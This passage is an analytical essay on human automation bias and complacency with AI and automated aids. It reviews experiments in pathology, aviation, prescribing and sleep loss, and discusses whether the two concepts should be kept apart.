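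The researchers counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it.

The 7% is not comparable with the 67% rate of commission errors in the prescribing experiment. It is a share of all assessments, many of which offered no opportunity for this error because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. A better measure of susceptibility would include only cases in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

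Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. When experts followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Each condition had only 19 of these errors, and their sizes varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Rosbach and colleagues found stronger statistical evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. They scored reliance from 0 to 1 by comparing the final estimate's distance from the expert's first estimate with its distance from the AI's estimate. The average score rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

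However, this score can be well above zero for someone who ignores the AI. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60%, and two weeks later the expert gives 50% only because it is hard to judge cells by eye. The score is then 0.5. Time pressure probably makes people's estimates less consistent, which could raise the score even if they don't rely on the AI any more than before. Asking some experts to repeat the task without AI would show how much of the score comes from this inconsistency.

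We also can't tell from the experiment whether time pressure affects the two errors alike, because the AI always gave an estimate and so omission errors couldn't occur. The researchers also didn't record how thoroughly experts examined the images, so even a real increase in reliance could come from less looking or from giving the AI more weight.

### Tired people who checked more

According to the 2010 model, tiredness is one of the states that should turn a tendency to pay less attention into a lapse. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids in states of sleep loss* (2011). Participants supervised a simulated system, using an automated aid to diagnose and manage faults, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake.

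Participants were more careful with the aid when they were tired, and less prone to complacency and automation bias. They did worse on secondary tasks, which suggests that they kept up their checks of the aid by giving those tasks less attention. They may have known that they were tired and tried to compensate.

This result goes against the simple prediction that any strain on attention makes people rely more on automation. It fits an account in which people choose how to divide their limited attention based on what they think is likely to go wrong. Someone who has stayed awake all night for an experiment has an obvious reason to be careful. A doctor or pilot used to working tired may not notice the risk, and may have no secondary task that they can safely neglect.

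## Whether to keep two concepts

Sleep loss and accountability each seemed to reduce both complacency and automation bias. This suggests that the two have something in common, but it doesn't show what that is. "One shared mechanism" can mean several things, and each meaning needs different evidence.

### What the two errors might share

Too much trust in a system might cause both errors, but only the omission error involves a loss of attention. An operator who trusts the system too much may stop watching the gauges and miss a fault that the alarm doesn't report. The same trust may lead the operator to read a gauge correctly but believe the aid instead.

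Automation bias and automation complacency might share one step, in which people withdraw attention from the raw data. Trust, workload and habit could all lead to errors, but only through that step. If so, two people who have taken in the same readings should be equally likely to make an error, however much each trusts the aid.

Automation bias and complacency might instead share only a symptom, with people checking less before both errors but for unrelated reasons. A busy operator may not have time to check the gauges, while someone with plenty of time may accept a recommendation unchecked because they think the decision is the machine's responsibility. An eye tracker would record less looking in both cases.

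The table shows how experiments could tell these possibilities apart.

| Change made by the researchers | Shared cause (trust) | Shared step (withdrawn attention) | Shared symptom (less checking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower people's trust in the aid | Both errors fall | Both fall, but only if people attend more | One error may fall without the other |
| Make people take in the raw data without changing their trust | Omission errors fall, but many commission errors remain | Both errors fall | Depends on whether less checking was causing the errors |
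| Remove a competing task | Little change unless trust changes | Both fall, if the task had drawn attention from both | Only the error that the task was causing falls |

The possibilities can also be combined. People might have different reasons for checking less, and checking less might still be the step that produces both errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey used more than one of these meanings. In their model, the shared step is withdrawn attention. But they also describe complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system" (quoted in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*). Here overtrust is a shared cause, and evidence for it wouldn't show that both errors involve a loss of attention.

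Skitka's flight experiment offers a little evidence of a shared cause. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (r = −0.44), as expected, but they also made fewer omission errors (r = −0.35). Their estimates of how many events the aid had missed predicted omission errors no better (r = −0.32). A general opinion of the aid may therefore have influenced both kinds of error. However, the students gave these estimates at the end of the session, and those who had caught more of the aid's mistakes would report more of them.

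### The case for a single concept

The simplest argument for merging the concepts is that omission errors already belong to both. Mosier and colleagues count them as automation bias when a cue replaces "vigilant information seeking", and this is hard to tell apart from checking too little. Less checking also tends to precede both kinds of error. Researchers could use a single measure, such as the share of the necessary raw data that a person examined, for both pilots and radiologists.

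Using two terms also makes research harder to find. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and treated automation bias and complacency as interchangeable. But they searched databases for "automation bias", "over-reliance" and "cognitive bias", not "complacency". They also checked reference lists, which may have filled some gaps, but they could easily have missed a study that examined how people monitor AI and used only the term "complacency".

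A single measure of attention wouldn't detect discounting, though. It could also average out a real difference between watching for unannounced faults and checking advice, since training with missed alarms improved only the watching for faults.

Neither concept fully contains the other. If an operator with too many displays checks one of them too rarely, without using any automated cue as a substitute, the lapse could count as complacency without automation bias. A doctor who examines all the evidence and still defers to a wrong automated recommendation could be showing automation bias without complacency.

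### True by definition?

Parasuraman and Manzey leave discounting out of their model. If "automation bias" means only the errors that remain, the claim that it comes from inattention can't be wrong, because no counterexample would count as automation bias. A theory of road accidents caused by ice can reasonably leave out drunk driving, but we can't then use it to show that ice causes most accidents.

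Manzey and colleagues' claim that the model covers most automation bias can be tested only if researchers define the errors without referring to their cause. They could include every case in which someone followed wrong advice that the available raw data contradicted. Attention might then explain 90% of the errors, or it might explain 40%, in which case the claim would be false.

Complacency has a similar problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that some researchers infer complacency only when an error has occurred, which is "somewhat circular" because the missed fault is then both the evidence for complacency and the thing complacency is supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid this by comparing operators' monitoring with a normative benchmark, if they can agree on one.

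Jovchevski and colleagues exclude from automation bias any errors that people make because of an unreasonable workload, since an operator who had no practical chance to use the contradictory information can't be blamed for ignoring it. In the 2010 model, by contrast, a heavy workload is one of the main reasons people withdraw attention. An overworked operator's error could therefore be typical automation bias under a psychologist's definition but excluded by a philosopher's.

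Parasuraman and Manzey can reply that they never claimed the two concepts were identical. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* calls them "different manifestations of overlapping automation-induced phenomena". Overlapping phenomena can differ in some respects, so a few cases of discounting don't refute the model. But we can't tell from the word "overlapping" how large the overlap is, and the model would be much less useful if most commission errors lay outside the overlap.

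### Shortcuts, authority and responsibility

Mosier and Skitka trace automation bias to causes that precede any loss of attention. People prefer to save mental effort, so they use the aid's output as a shortcut. They may also see the computer as an authority that knows more than they do. And they may feel that the aid shares responsibility for the task, which can lead to social loafing, as it can with a human partner.

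Shortcuts, authority and shared responsibility could each cause people to check less. If so, the two accounts are compatible, because Mosier and Skitka explain why attention lapses and the 2010 model explains what happens next. The accounts conflict only if these factors also cause errors in people who have paid full attention.

Skitka reasoned that if people make commission errors because they don't check, then omission and commission errors are both problems of vigilance. But if people do check and then discount what they find, the two errors come from fundamentally different processes. She tested this with written scenarios, so participants didn't need to look for anything.

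One scenario was based on a 1992 flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues. Jovchevski and colleagues report that an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire, and that 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. In Skitka's version, the computer indicated a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. She told students how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would turn off. Two other scenarios involved a car and a nuclear power plant.

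Skitka varied the reliabilities so that neither source had an overall advantage. She scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. Across 200 students in total, average scores were 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the power plant. Because students showed no general preference for the computer, Skitka concluded that commission errors in her flight experiments came from failing to check, not from discounting.

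The scenarios show that people don't automatically prefer a computer to an equally reliable gauge. But by stating how reliable each was, Skitka removed one likely cause of discounting, which is overestimating the computer's reliability. This objection is weaker for her own flight experiment, where students underestimated the aid, than for settings where people overestimate it.

In the car and power plant scenarios, one source indicated that action was needed while the other indicated that nothing was wrong, and students tended to follow the one that favored action. This is another cause of error, and it has little to do with attention or trust. In the power plant scenario, the average score was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges implied one. The tendency was stronger when failing to act could release radiation.

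This preference for action could have contributed to the commission errors in the flight experiments, where the aid wrongly directed students to act. But it should reduce omission errors, because someone who notices a gauge in the red zone while the aid is silent will be inclined to act.

The importance of authority may depend on how easy the raw data are to see. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that a belief in the superior judgment of computers was only weakly related to commission errors. In their earlier work, where all the relevant information was easy to access, the same belief had strongly predicted whether people followed advice that other information contradicted. Skitka's group suggested that vigilance and effort matter more when information is harder to obtain. If so, an experiment that hides every reading behind a click may make attention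 seem more important than it would be in a control room where every gauge is visible.

Jovchevski and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants studied another player's past choices and judged whether that player would cooperate before receiving any advice, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when an AI system advised it. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect.

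These participants had already considered the evidence, so a failure to check is an unlikely explanation. The result supports the idea that a machine's authority can change a decision directly. But predicting what a stranger will do is much less certain than reading a gauge, and a participant could reasonably suspect that the AI system had information they lacked.

Trust isn't the only possible source of shared errors, either. Alberdi and colleagues argue that people may hand over responsibility to a tool they don't trust, just because it is there. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports a survey of 475 people. Their attitudes to monitoring helped predict how often they said they would check automation in imagined situations, even after accounting for their general trust in machines. Both sets of answers came from the same questionnaire, so they may not reflect how people would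 behave.

### What researchers can measure before a failure

Researchers can measure complacency while the automation is working perfectly, but a commission error requires wrong advice. This difference does not by itself justify keeping the concepts apart, because it is between a behaviour and an outcome. An omission error also requires a failure, and researchers can record how thoroughly people verify advice while it is still correct.

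Discounting is the real exception, because nobody can discount contradictory data until the automation and the raw data disagree. Even if someone checks every correct diagnosis for a year, we can't tell from the record whether they would overrule a wrong one. Researchers can create a disagreement in a simulator, but a hospital monitoring how its staff use an aid would have to wait for a real one or add a test case.

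The remedies might also differ. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish *weak* automation bias, in which people follow a cue without consulting the evidence against it, from *strong* automation bias, in which they know about that evidence but follow the cue anyway because they treat the machine's judgment as more authoritative than their own. They consider the weak form similar to complacency and a kind of negligence. A reason to check the evidence could help people with the weak form, but people with the strong form already know about the evidence and need a reason to rely on their own judgment.

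Jovchevski and colleagues recommend the same tools for both complacency and automation bias: *reflection machines* and *defeaters*, which deliberately add friction so that users think critically about the system's output. Questioning a recommendation could prompt a negligent user to look and a deferential one to reconsider. It does nothing for an operator whose alarm has stayed silent, because there is no recommendation to question. Whether a system is silent or giving advice may therefore matter more to designers than the difference between complacency and automation bias.

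### How later authors use the terms

Later authors disagree about what each term covers. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, lists automation-induced complacency as one of several synonyms for automation bias. In her own experiment, 26 general practitioners each prescribed for 20 simulated patients, then saw a computer's advice and could change their answers. Goddard counted automation bias whenever a correct prescription became incorrect, which happened in 5.2% of the 520 cases. This design could hardly detect complacency, because the doctors had to work through each case before seeing the advice and so couldn't use it to skip that work.

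Other reviews keep both terms but define them incompatibly. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as accepting a system's guidance and no longer looking for confirmatory evidence, which many researchers would call complacency. It calls complacency a "related concept", in which people miss the errors of a generally reliable system when they are busy or near the end of a shift. *Augmentation or erosion?* defines automation bias as accepting recommendations while disregarding contradictory information, which doesn't obviously cover a missed alarm.

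*Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* uses complacency as the broader term, covering lost skills and reduced awareness of what the automation is doing. It also links over-reliance to both omission and commission errors. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats complacency and automation bias as two related causes of misuse that both lead to a lack of monitoring. This account is circular if complacency is itself a lack of monitoring.

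The researchers most closely associated with the debate haven't settled on one usage either. Wickens and colleagues kept the two terms separate in 2015, while Manzey and colleagues included discounting in "automation bias" in 2012, making the term broader than in the 2010 model.

Authors who merge the terms may still need the distinction between attention and judgment. Romeo and Conti say that some aspects of automation bias come from limits on attention and working memory, while others are "decisional". Drawing on later work by Wickens and colleagues, they link the decisional aspects to people's tendency to save mental effort. They add that people may look for information that confirms what they already believe.

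### Recording checking, noticing and deciding separately

A middle position is to keep both terms but stop using them to classify errors. Researchers would instead report whether people checked the raw data, whether they noticed the problem, and what they decided to do about it. They would report this separately for periods when the automation was silent and periods when it gave advice.

| | Automation is silent | Automation gives advice |
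|---|---|---|
| Checking | How often the person looked at the raw data, compared with a benchmark | What share of the necessary raw data the person examined before accepting the advice |
| Noticing | Whether the person can report the abnormal reading | Whether the person can report the reading that contradicts the advice |
| Deciding | Whether the person acted on the reading without an alarm | Whether the person rejected the advice |

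Complacency would then mean too little checking in either column. Automation bias could still mean using the automation in place of one's own search and judgment, but anyone reporting it would have to say where the process went wrong.

The division into weak and strong automation bias has no clear place for someone who looks at the relevant information without taking it in. That person has tried to verify the advice, so the bias isn't weak, but hasn't noticed any contradiction, so it isn't strong either.

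Jovchevski and colleagues' examples show why this matters. They cite the electronic prescribing experiment as evidence of weak bias, but in about a third of the commission errors, students had already opened the decisive entry. They cite the pathologists' tumour-cell estimates as a close match for strong bias, but the pathologists had made their own estimates at least two weeks before they saw the AI system's, so some may no longer have had a contrary judgment in mind.

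The deciding row needs careful interpretation, because following wrong advice can be reasonable. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities justify, no matter how unsure people are of their own judgment. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but defers to an AI system's contrary assessment, despite knowing that the system's data underrepresent people with the applicant's kind of irregular income.

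The example is convincing because the officer knows about a specific flaw that affects this case. So before calling a decision biased, researchers would need to know what the person knew about the aid's weaknesses and how accurate the person and the aid usually are.

Most existing experiments can't be reclassified this way because the researchers recorded errors, and sometimes gaze or clicks, but not what people had noticed. Reviewers would have to mark what people noticed as unknown instead of inferring inattention from the error.
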